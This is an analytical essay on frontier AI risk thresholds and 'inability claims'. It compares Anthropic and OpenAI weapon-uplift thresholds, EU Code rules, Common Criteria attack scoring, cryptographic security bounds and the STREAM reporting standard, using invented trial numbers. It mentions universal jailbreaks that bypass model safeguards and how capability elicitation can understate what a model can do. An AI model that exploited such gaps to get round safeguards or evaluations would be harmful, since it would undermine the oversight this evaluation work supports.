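Anthropic's threshold for its weaker actor, a person or group with a basic technical background, leaves an important assumption unstated. When the company revised its security standard in May 2025, it explained that this threat involves large numbers of users who get access to a model without safeguards. It thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any question, than through theft of the model. The danger therefore adds up across many people who each have a small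 chance of success. A limit on one graduate's chance of success would be a poor way to limit that total, as the earlier example of 1,000 novices showed.

The stronger actor has changed more often.

| Version | Actor | What the model does for the actor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes | Substantially uplifts their ability to develop weapons |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Assists them |
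| 3.3, May 2026 | A well-resourced team | Takes the place of a world-leading specialist |

The move from states to teams brought in private groups, which have neither legal protection nor government laboratories. The second change, from "moderately resourced" to "well-resourced", may not mean a richer attacker. The footnotes in version 3.4 give the example of a well-resourced team with millions of dollars and support from people who recently finished PhDs at leading universities. In Goemans and colleagues' cyber template, a moderately resourced state has between $1 million and $10 million. Anthropic may therefore have had roughly the same attacker in mind, though readers could not know this without the footnote.

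The bigger change in version 3.3 is that the team must be able to use the model to design and deploy a novel weapon from beginning to end, where it would otherwise have had to recruit "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". Another footnote gives hundreds as an example of a small number. This affects how high the threshold is, because the three-hundredth best specialist in a field is presumably easier to replace than the third best.

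Anthropic has described the change in two ways. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) wrote that version 3.3 "revises our threshold" so that it better tracks the threat of concern. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, its published account of that model's tests and safeguards, it called the change a clarification of what it had always meant. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by a service that monitors companies' documents, quotes the passage. In it, Anthropic adds that its arguments for why past models did not cross the old threshold would also show that they don't cross the new one. ("CB-2" is Anthropic's label for the threshold on novel weapons.)

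That last claim is mostly right, and it is weaker than it sounds. If a model can't give an expert team significant help, it can hardly replace the specialist the team needs most. So an argument that a model falls short of the old threshold nearly always applies to the new one too. The exception would be a model that only a richer team could exploit, which hardly matters if the two teams have similar budgets.

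A model can give significant help without replacing anybody, so the inference doesn't work in the other direction. To see how large the difference can be, suppose that a project has four stages, all of which must succeed, and that a team has a 30% chance at each stage by itself. A world-leading specialist would raise all four chances to 90%, while a model would raise three of them to 90% and leave the fourth at 30%.

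| Team | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.3⁴ | 0.8% |
| With the model | 0.9³ × 0.3 | 22% |
| With the specialist | 0.9⁴ | 66% |

The model makes the team 27 times as likely to succeed, so it has crossed the old threshold on any ordinary understanding of "assist". It hasn't crossed the new one, because the team is still only a third as likely to succeed as it would be with the specialist, and the team still has to find somebody for the last stage. Earlier verdicts of "not crossed" therefore still stand under the new wording, but a later model could cross the old threshold without crossing the new one. Calling the change a clarification is fair as a statement about Anthropic's intentions, which outsiders can't check, but "revises" describes the text more accurately.

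There is a good argument for the new wording. Almost any competent assistant helps experts somewhat, as does a search engine, so models may cross a "significant help" threshold too early for it to distinguish dangerous models from merely useful ones. If such weapons are rare mainly because very few people know how to develop them, the danger comes when that knowledge stops being scarce, which is the point the new threshold is meant to mark. The new threshold also specifies what the actor would otherwise have to do, which the old description didn't.

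Scarcity can decline gradually, so a threshold set at full replacement of the specialist gives a late warning. In the example, most of the *relative* gain comes before the model can replace the specialist. The team's chance rises 27-fold with the model, then only threefold more when the specialist covers the fourth stage.

It would also be very hard to test directly. A direct test would compare teams that have the model with teams that have a specialist. If there are 300 such specialists in the world, a trial with 25 teams per group would need one in twelve of them, and each team would need millions of dollars. Those demands alone mean nobody will run the trial, and it would also require the teams to design a weapon. In practice, developers have to rely on harmless proxy tasks and expert opinion about which part of the specialist's knowledge a model still lacks.

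### How can Mythos 5 give significant uplift and stay below the threshold?

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, the month after version 3.3 took effect. It concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. These two statements may seem contradictory.

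They are compatible because uplift compares the actor with and without the model, while the threshold compares the model with a specialist. The team in the four-stage example gets enormous uplift and remains below the threshold. The cyber template also sets the bar at a more skilled person's level, but defines any result below that bar as no uplift. Anthropic's card uses "uplift" in its ordinary sense, so it reports below-threshold uplift, which the template's definition would hide.

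A model also stays below the threshold if it fails any one of the other conditions. The weapon has to be novel, so a model that greatly helps a team with known weapons doesn't qualify, however rich the team is. The help has to extend from design to deployment, so a model that is excellent at the early stages but poor at one later stage doesn't meet the threshold. The weapon also has to be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19.

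Some of these conditions are more reassuring than others. If Mythos 5 stays below the threshold because it helps only with known weapons, well-resourced attackers are still more dangerous than before, but in ways that defenders have some experience of. If it helps with novel weapons but fails at one stage, the risk may depend on how easily a team can get past that stage by other means, such as already employing someone with the missing skill. If the team in the example can manage the fourth stage itself with 90% probability, its chance of completing the project is 2.4% without the model (0.3³ × 0.9) and 66% with it. The model is as useful to that team as the specialist, while the first team, which lacks the skill, has only a 22% chance with the same model.

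The phrase "a well-resourced team" needs care because teams with the same money and number of PhDs can lack different things. A model that lets one realistic team do without the specialist crosses a threshold defined by whether *a* team could do so, but it may not cross one defined by a typical team. Anthropic's footnote helps by limiting the question to the sorts of teams realistic for actual attackers, but it doesn't specify how many of those teams must succeed.

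Anthropic may well have reached a different verdict on Mythos 5 under version 3.0. "Can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" is very close to a description of assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, particularly if the two kinds of team have similar budgets. But the old threshold was also about novel weapons, so the model would have stayed below both thresholds if the uplift that Anthropic found is confined to known weapons. The two headline conclusions are not enough to determine which weapons the uplift covers. Of the models discussed here, Mythos 5 is the one for which the revised wording is most likely to have decided the outcome.

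The verdict affects which protections Anthropic applies. For known weapons, the company already uses what it calls ASL-3 protections, which include programs that block dangerous exchanges, checks on trusted users and security against theft. If a model crosses the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses and to send policymakers recommendations about the most worrying threats. For the whole industry, it recommends going further at that point, so that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to get round the safeguards reliably or steal the model. This would probably require security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet those industry-wide recommendations by itself.

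That recommendation doesn't match the threshold that triggers it. Once a model has crossed the threshold, the developer should argue strongly that threat actors will not become *significantly more likely* to cause this kind of harm, whether they use the product or steal the model. This is an uplift standard, but the threshold is a substitution standard. In the four-stage example, the model makes the team 27 times as likely to succeed, yet the developer doesn't have to show that its safeguards prevent this, because the model can't replace the specialist.

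Anthropic found significant uplift from Mythos 5 with its safeguards off, which does not show that the released model gave attackers that uplift. Even so, "did not cross the threshold" is a poor summary of the capability result, because the threshold verdict mainly shows which of Anthropic's rules applied. The uplift finding shows more about the added danger.

### Who falls between the thresholds?

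Both companies pair weaker actors with known weapons and stronger actors with novel ones:

| | Known weapon | Novel weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Basic technical background | OpenAI's High and Anthropic's first threshold | – |
| Expert or well-resourced team | – | OpenAI's Critical and Anthropic's second threshold |

The empty cell at the top right is probably not a problem, because a model that lets beginners invent new weapons would almost certainly let experts do so too, and so would cross the higher threshold.

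The bottom-left cell is more worrying, because a model that gives experts a lot of help with known weapons but is too unreliable for beginners crosses neither threshold. The model in the earlier example that was right half the time belongs here. If experts benefit first, models will fall in this cell before they reach High.

Some experts must need no help with known weapons, so their uplift will be small, and this is one defence of the gap. But an expert in one part of the work can be a beginner in another, and in the earlier two-step example the person with some training gained the most. It is unclear whether that person counts as having "a basic relevant technical background". OpenAI's phrase "anyone with" could set a minimum, which would include trained people, or it could describe people who have only the basics. If OpenAI means a minimum, it could close much of the gap by saying so.

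### How far below the threshold must a model be?

OpenAI's testing rules specify some of the resources that the thresholds omit. OpenAI wants its evaluations to approximate everything that the adversary in the threat model could elicit from the model. Evaluators therefore use the most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available software around the model. If OpenAI is going to release the weights, it may also train the model further, since attackers could do the same. These rules cover elicitation but not working hours, materials or the number of attempts.

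OpenAI sensibly treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, so a result below the threshold doesn't show that the model itself is below it. If tests suggest a novice has a 3% chance of success and the limit is 5%, the developer still has to estimate how much better an attacker might do with next year's software. AISI's findings on larger token budgets suggest that the margin between the test result and the limit may need to be large. OpenAI says it takes this uncertainty into account but doesn't say how much margin it leaves.

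Anthropic's first policy mentioned using 1% of a model's compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between the tested model and the threshold. Anthropic dropped both in October 2024 because it thought such specifics went out of date and the science could not support a precise buffer. It also replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement that its developers make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold, with elicitation matched to the effort that attackers would probably make. Under the current policy, Anthropic says it can't specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

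The change has some merit, because a fixed test can become too easy within months, and a developer who must follow it may ignore better evidence. But if neither the tests nor the size of effect is fixed beforehand, the people who want to release the model have the most freedom to decide what the results mean. Anthropic recognises this problem. It writes that one organisation's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and recommends that third parties eventually judge such arguments.

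OpenAI's process is somewhat more structured. Its automated evaluations have "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached a capability level. The framework itself doesn't include these scores. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews all the evidence. If the scores are low, it may conclude without further work that the model is below the threshold, or it may ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. When a model appears safe, the decision therefore depends mostly on the automated tests, and this is when missing an ability would matter most.

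### What does the EU Code of Practice ask for?

Companies have so far chosen these assumptions for themselves. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its chapter on safety and security, developers of the most capable models are expected to work out scenarios for each serious risk, including chemical and biological attacks and large-scale cyberattacks. They must normally define risk tiers in terms of a model's capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached.

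The Code requires elicitation to match what the misusers in the scenario could realistically achieve, so a developer can't follow it properly without deciding who those misusers are. The Code describes weapons risk as either lower barriers for malicious actors or greater impact from what they do. These roughly match the split between novices with known weapons and experts with novel ones, but the Code doesn't limit either kind of risk to one kind of actor. It could therefore cover significant help to experts with known weapons, which neither company's thresholds clearly do.

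The Code still leaves each developer to define its own tiers. The word "measurable" rules out wording that no test could bear on, but it doesn't set a number for "meaningful", a budget for the novice or a year for the baseline.

Companies may also keep the definitions they use for legal compliance separate from their own. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the EU Code and California's law on advanced AI, but the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. According to the new document, the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, and only the legal definition depends on how much computing a model took to train. Anthropic also covers the definitions in laws such as California's in separate documents. A statement that a model poses no catastrophic risk may therefore be true under one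 of a company's frameworks and false under the other.

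## How can an inability claim be written so that others can check it?

Long before AI developers, laboratories that certify security products and cryptographers who design encryption had to argue that an attacker would fail. In both fields, the claim itself includes a description of the attacker.

### How certifiers score an attack

The Common Criteria are an international standard for certifying products such as smartcards and network equipment. The vendor states which attackers the product should resist. An evaluation laboratory then looks for weaknesses and works out how much each attack would demand of an attacker, which the standard calls attack potential. Under the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), evaluators calculate attack potential by scoring five factors and adding the scores.

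| Factor | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day | 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman | 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 for public information | 11 for secrets that only a few insiders know |
| Window of opportunity | 0 for unlimited access | 10 for at least a month of access, or at least 100 copies of the product |
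| Equipment | 0 for standard tools | 9 for several kinds of custom-made equipment |

Motivation earns no points, because except at the extremes it is hard to infer from it how likely an attack is.

Suppose a laboratory finds a weakness in an office router. An expert with specialised equipment could exploit it within two weeks. Someone who is proficient but not an expert, using standard equipment, would need three months. The last column adds a hypothetical AI model that lets the proficient person finish in two weeks.

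| Factor | Expert | Proficient person | Proficient person with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 17 | 9 |

Time, skill and equipment can partly replace one another, so evaluators use the combination with the lowest total, which is 16 points without the model. They convert this total into a level, from Basic to Beyond High. The product fails if an attacker at the certified level could carry out the attack. If the attack needs the next level up, evaluators report it as a residual vulnerability. According to FMV, a Swedish certification body, an evaluation against Basic attackers does not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more. A buyer can therefore see which attackers the certificate does not cover.

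With the AI model, the total drops from 16 to 9. If the certificate covered attacks of up to 12 points (a number picked for this example), the same, unchanged router would have passed before the model came out and failed afterwards.

The method also has a baseline, implied by the word "standard". Standard equipment is whatever attackers can readily get, including free downloads and simple attack scripts, so a free AI model presumably counts as standard as soon as it is released. The baseline therefore changes over time, but it has no date attached.

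The points are rough. The methodology describes them as "not mathematically proven" and says they may need adjusting for different technologies. Smartcard evaluators use another scale, described in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), which scores the work of finding an attack separately from the work of carrying it out and then adds the two scores. The distinction matters when somebody publishes a script, because later attackers can skip the work of finding the attack. An AI model could also let attackers skip that work when they would never have found the weakness themselves.

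A total also describes a single attack, not how far it can spread. In a presentation on attack ratings, GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure devices, called the scaling of attacks "catastrophic" and noted that current ratings do not really account for attacks with several parts. Both gaps would matter at least as much for AI, which can repeat an attack easily and link its steps together.

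### What a cryptographer promises

Cryptographers word their claims more strictly. In concrete security, they claim that no attacker limited to running time t gains an advantage above ε, and they give numbers for both t and ε.

To define "advantage", cryptographers imagine a game. The attacker hands over two messages and gets back an encrypted version of one of them, chosen by a coin toss. The attacker then has to guess which message it was. A blind guess is right half the time, and the advantage is how far the attacker's chance exceeds one half. In lecture slides on the subject, Laud (2008) writes the requirement for a whole class of attackers. For every attacker in the class,

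Pr[the guess is right] ≤ ½ + ε

The attacker's advantage is the difference between their actual chance of success and a stated baseline, which is the chance of success by blind guessing. These two chances are analogous to p₁ and p₀ in an uplift study.

Whether the claim is true can depend on the running time. The DES cipher has a 56-bit key, so there are about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible keys. Suppose an attacker can test a billion keys per second and guesses at random if none of the tested keys works.

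| Running time | Chance of finding the key | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.12% | 0.06 points |
| One year | 44% | 22 points |

The claim that "the attacker gains less than one point" is true if this attack runs for a day but badly wrong if it runs for a year. With a 128-bit key, the chance of finding the key in a year would be about 1 in 10²².

The table covers only one attack, but the definition requires a limit on all of them. Cryptographers establish this limit by proving that anyone who could break the encryption method could also break the cipher inside it with a limited amount of extra work. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) gives such limits for popular ways of using a cipher. The proofs assume that the cipher itself is strong, which nobody has proved. People believe it is because experts have tried to break it for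 years and failed.

AI developers can copy the form of this claim, stating the budget and the largest tolerable advantage. Bellare and colleagues also looked for tight limits, meaning limits that a known attack comes close to reaching. An AI developer could likewise publish the best result anyone has got out of the model next to the limit, so that readers can see the gap between them.

Developers can't copy the cryptographer's claim that no attacker will succeed. In a cryptographer's security game, an attacker is any program that finishes within time t, so a proof can cover programs that nobody has thought of. No such definition covers everything a person might try with an AI model, such as asking a friend, combining two models, picking an easier target or bribing an employee. A trial observes a few hundred people at most and estimates their average performance, which is little evidence of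 how well the best of them can do. Even a cipher's proof covers only the attacks that the game allows, so it doesn't rule out theft of the key.

The Common Criteria are therefore the closer model for AI. Like a claim that a model lacks a capability, a Common Criteria certificate rests on competent people having looked for attacks and found none below a stated level. That conclusion needs an expiry date, unlike a proof.

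### What do developers report now?

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and non-profits. STREAM has 28 criteria, several of which concern the actor, the budget or the baseline. A report can satisfy each criterion fully, partly or not at all.

| Assumption | What STREAM asks for | What a report may still leave out |
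|---|---|---|
| Actor | The type of actor, the means of misuse and the AI capabilities that would help | How much money and time the actor has |
| Resource budget | For full marks, the limits on the model's tokens or running time; for human test-takers, their time and tools | How many attempts an attacker would get |
| Baseline | The scores and qualifications of human participants, or a reason for having none and some other comparison | What the actor could do without the model |

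The sample text that comes with the standard describes a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree. A developer who copied the sample would state a budget, but the rules do not require one.

In STREAM, "baseline" also usually means a score to compare the model against, such as that of human experts on the same questions, rather than what an attacker has without the model. This is because the first version covers benchmarks, which test a model without a human user. McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary guidance for trials with people.

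Other criteria would help outsiders check a claim whatever the type of test. Developers should state which scores would rule a capability in or out, whether they chose those scores before running the test, and what evidence would have changed their conclusion. They should also predict how much better the model might do within three to six months, or within 12 to 24 months if anyone can download it. In the sample text, a model moves up a risk level if it meets at least three of five conditions, which the developer has lodged in advance with government institutes in Britain and the United States. One condition is a novice uplift of at least 30 percentage points. This is only an illustration, but developers need to publish the number so that readers can judge results against it. The six-month novice who went from 2% to 14% in an earlier example gained 12 points, well short of that threshold.

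*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) grades the reports for three models from spring 2025 against the STREAM criteria. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. For 16 of the 23 criteria considered across the reports, at least one company's report met the criterion at least partly.

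No report met the remaining seven, which include giving full details of elicitation and stating which results would have led the developer to a different conclusion. Without the elicitation details, an outsider can't tell how hard the evaluators tried to draw out the capability. Anthropic did publish a threshold for each test, but didn't say how it would combine the results into a verdict.

Missing details can hide how capable a model is, as two cases show. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the other three. On a virology test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one right answer. When they had to find all the right answers, which is harder, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The first version suggested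 no progress, perhaps because its questions were too easy to reveal a difference between the models.

The graders had all helped write the standard, and the three reports were published before it. The graders sent their grades to the companies for comment, and it seemed to them that reporting had become more detailed over time. The grades are therefore a poor guide to the reports of late 2026, but they provide a good list of what to look for in them.

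### One vague sentence, rewritten

"The model gives no meaningful uplift for cyberattack" names none of the things a reader would need to test it. Here is one way to complete it for an invented model:

> With its safeguards switched off, the model raises the share of people who complete every step of an attack on a specified test network by less than 5 percentage points. The people have technical jobs but no security training. Each works alone for up to 40 hours over four weeks, can spend up to $1,000 on computing, and may restart as often as time and money allow. They are compared with similar people who have the same time and money and can use internet search and any AI model that was publicly available on the day the trial began. The claim holds only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the rise is below 5 points. It expires after six months, or earlier if the model's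 weights become public, the price of running the model halves, or new software lets the model complete steps that it failed in the trial.

The sentence has become a paragraph, but now it can be wrong. Suppose 300 people work with the model and 300 without it, and that nine and six of them complete the attack. The shares are 3% and 2%, a rise of 1 point. By the usual approximation, the upper end of the interval is

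1 + 1.645 × 100 × √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 300 + 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 300) ≈ 3.1 points

So the claim stands. (The approximation is crude with so few successes, and a real trial should use a more exact method.)

A numerical limit also lets readers dispute how large a rise is acceptable, which they could not do if the claim only used the word "meaningful". If 1,000 such people attacked networks like this one, a rise of 3.1 points would mean 31 more successful attacks, and a rise just under the limit would mean nearly 50. A reader who thinks that is too many can argue for a lower limit.

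### Which new facts would defeat the claim?

Goemans and colleagues drew their cyber template as a diagram of claims, arguments and evidence, with side-claims for whatever each argument takes for granted.

For the rewritten claim, the upper claim is that the model gives such people little help against real company networks, and the lower claim is that the rise in the trial was below 5 points. Its parts belong in different places, and a different kind of fact would defeat each one.

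| Part | Place in the diagram | New fact that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Upper claim, with a side-claim that the participants resemble real attackers | Real attackers have much more practice with AI agents than the participants had |
| Resource budget | Upper claim, with a side-claim that such attackers rarely spend more | Court records show that many of them spend $5,000 |
| Baseline | Upper claim, with a side-claim that attackers have the tools the control group had | The AI model that the control group used most goes off the market |
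| Task | The argument that lets the test network stand in for real ones | Most small companies' networks turn out to be easier to attack |
| Measure | Lower claim | Attackers use the model to attack ten times as many companies, with the same chance of success each time |
| Limit | Lower claim, with a side-claim about the number of attackers | There are 10,000 would-be attackers and not 1,000 |
| Confidence | Evidence, in the form of the results and the plan registered beforehand | An audit finds that five people with the model had succeeded, though graders recorded them as failures |
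| Expiry | A side-claim that the trial's conditions still hold, supported by monitoring | New software gets the model past a step where it used to fail |

These facts would affect the claim in different ways. The five mistaken failures would raise the upper end of the interval from 3.1 to just over 5 points, so the claim would fail by its own rule. If attackers hit ten times as many companies, the trial result would still be correct, but it would no longer support the upper claim. None of the eight facts would prove that the model is dangerous, but they would oblige the developer to find new support for the claim or withdraw it.

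Somebody has to watch for these facts, as the cyber template already requires for novel attacks. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer has already decided. An expiry date gives some protection against this, because the claim lapses even if nobody has reviewed it.

### How far does the conclusion hold?

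A claim may hold under the conditions tested but fail under slightly different ones. Evaluators can check for this by changing one part of the claim at a time and seeing whether the conclusion still holds. All the results below are invented, with 300 people in each group.

| What changes | Without the model | With the model | Rise | Upper end | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 3% | 1 point | 3.1 points | Yes |
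| Actor: security professionals | 30% | 32% | 2 points | 8.2 points | No |
| Resource budget: $10,000 | 5% | 12% | 7 points | 10.7 points | No |
| Baseline: internet search without AI | 0.3% | 3% | 2.7 points | 4.4 points | Yes |
| Task: a network with fewer protections | 6% | 14% | 8 points | 12 points | No |
| Measure: a ratio, which must stay below 2 | 2% | 3% | 1.5 times | 3.5 times | No |
| Limit: 3 points | 2% | 3% | 1 point | 3.1 points | No |
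| Confidence: 99% | 2% | 3% | 1 point | 4 points | Yes |
| Expiry: six months later, with better software | 2% | 8% | 6 points | 8.9 points | No |

The conclusion still holds under a stricter standard of confidence. It also holds against a baseline without AI, although the model then makes success nine times as likely. It does not hold with a larger budget, an easier network or six months of progress in software. A developer with these results could say that, for now, people with $1,000 and no security training get little extra help against a well-protected network, but claiming "no meaningful uplift for cyberattack" would greatly overstate the results.

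The professionals' row also fails, but because the groups are too small. Their chance of success rises by only 2 points, but results near 30% vary more from one sample to the next than results near 2%, so 300 people per group can't rule out a rise of 8 points. With the same percentages, it would take about 1,300 people per group to rule out a rise of more than 5 points. The data for professionals neither support the claim nor show that the model helps them too much.

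Changing one part at a time can miss the effects of combinations. AISI's models could use 50 million tokens only after it added a tool for keeping track of earlier work, so extra money and better software may each add little alone but a great deal together. If a developer expects both to change before the claim expires, the grid needs a row in which both change.

### Is so much detail worth the trouble?

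The most serious complaint is that the numbers give a false sense of precision. Nobody knows how a 5-point rise on a test network translates into real attacks, and a reader may mistake "less than 5 points, with 95% confidence" for a measurement of risk. Goemans and colleagues kept their top claim in words to avoid this, and they were probably right. But the worry applies only to the top claim. The lower claim is about how many people completed the attack, which is a fact about the trial and is naturally reported as a number. Leaving the number out doesn't make the judgement more modest, because the developer still has to decide whether 5 points is acceptable, even if they don't say so.

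The complaint does count against copying the Common Criteria's practice of adding up points. This treats an expert's skill, at 6 points, as worth slightly less than two months of work, at 7. Certifiers can accept this equivalence because they have applied it to many similar products. For AI models, it would be a guess and would change as models improved. It seems better to list the actor's skill, time and money separately.

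The invented trial needs up to 24,000 hours of participant time, about as much as Active Site's laboratory trial allowed. It would cost about $1.8 million, assuming $50 an hour plus $1,000 of computing per person. Testing all 18 combinations of three actors, three budgets and two baselines would cost over $32 million and take far longer than developers usually leave for testing before a release.

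A developer can state a claim fully without running a trial for every combination. A developer who has tested one combination can claim only that one and list the rest as untested, much as a certificate against Basic attackers leaves out stronger ones. The grid's rows for measure, limit and confidence need no new data because they reuse the data from the same trial. Cheap tests can also rule out some claims before anyone recruits a participant. If $10,000 would pay for ten runs of the model working alone, and it completes the attack in several of them, no developer should claim that people with $10,000 would fail. Writing the claim is quick. McCaslin and colleagues drafted their own sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

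A company that wants to release its model can also choose the assumptions that favor an inability claim, such as the weakest actor, the smallest budget and the strongest baseline, and still report every detail honestly. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can satisfy STREAM even if the tests it describes are badly flawed. A precise public test may even be easier to cheat, and they cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars.

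Readers can see a favourable assumption only if the developer has written it down. The grid makes such a choice harder to defend because it also shows the results for the next actor or budget. Developers could also report what help they know the model gives to the next stronger actor, as certifiers do with residual vulnerabilities. Smartcard vendors share a points scale, which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reissued in 2025. Similarly, a government institute could publish half a dozen standard attacker profiles for AI tests and keep some of the test tasks secret. Companies would then have less room to choose their own assumptions, though any error in the institute's profiles would affect all of them.

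Finally, a detailed attacker profile might help attackers, depending on which details the developer publishes. A list of the steps at which participants got stuck shows attackers what to work on or whom to hire, while a description such as "a technical job, no security training, 40 hours and $1,000" doesn't explain how to carry out an attack. The grid itself may be sensitive if it reveals that a certain model is especially useful to people with $10,000.

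STREAM lets developers leave such details out if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and the published report includes a statement from that body. Outsiders have to trust the independent body, so its statement should be as specific as the claim. It could confirm, for instance, that the test network was no harder to attack than the real networks it represents, that the participants had the budget the developer reported, and that the developer set the 5-point limit before seeing any results. In 2024, before STREAM, OpenAI partly solved the same problem by publishing a sample question from its biology tests with the dangerous parts blacked out.
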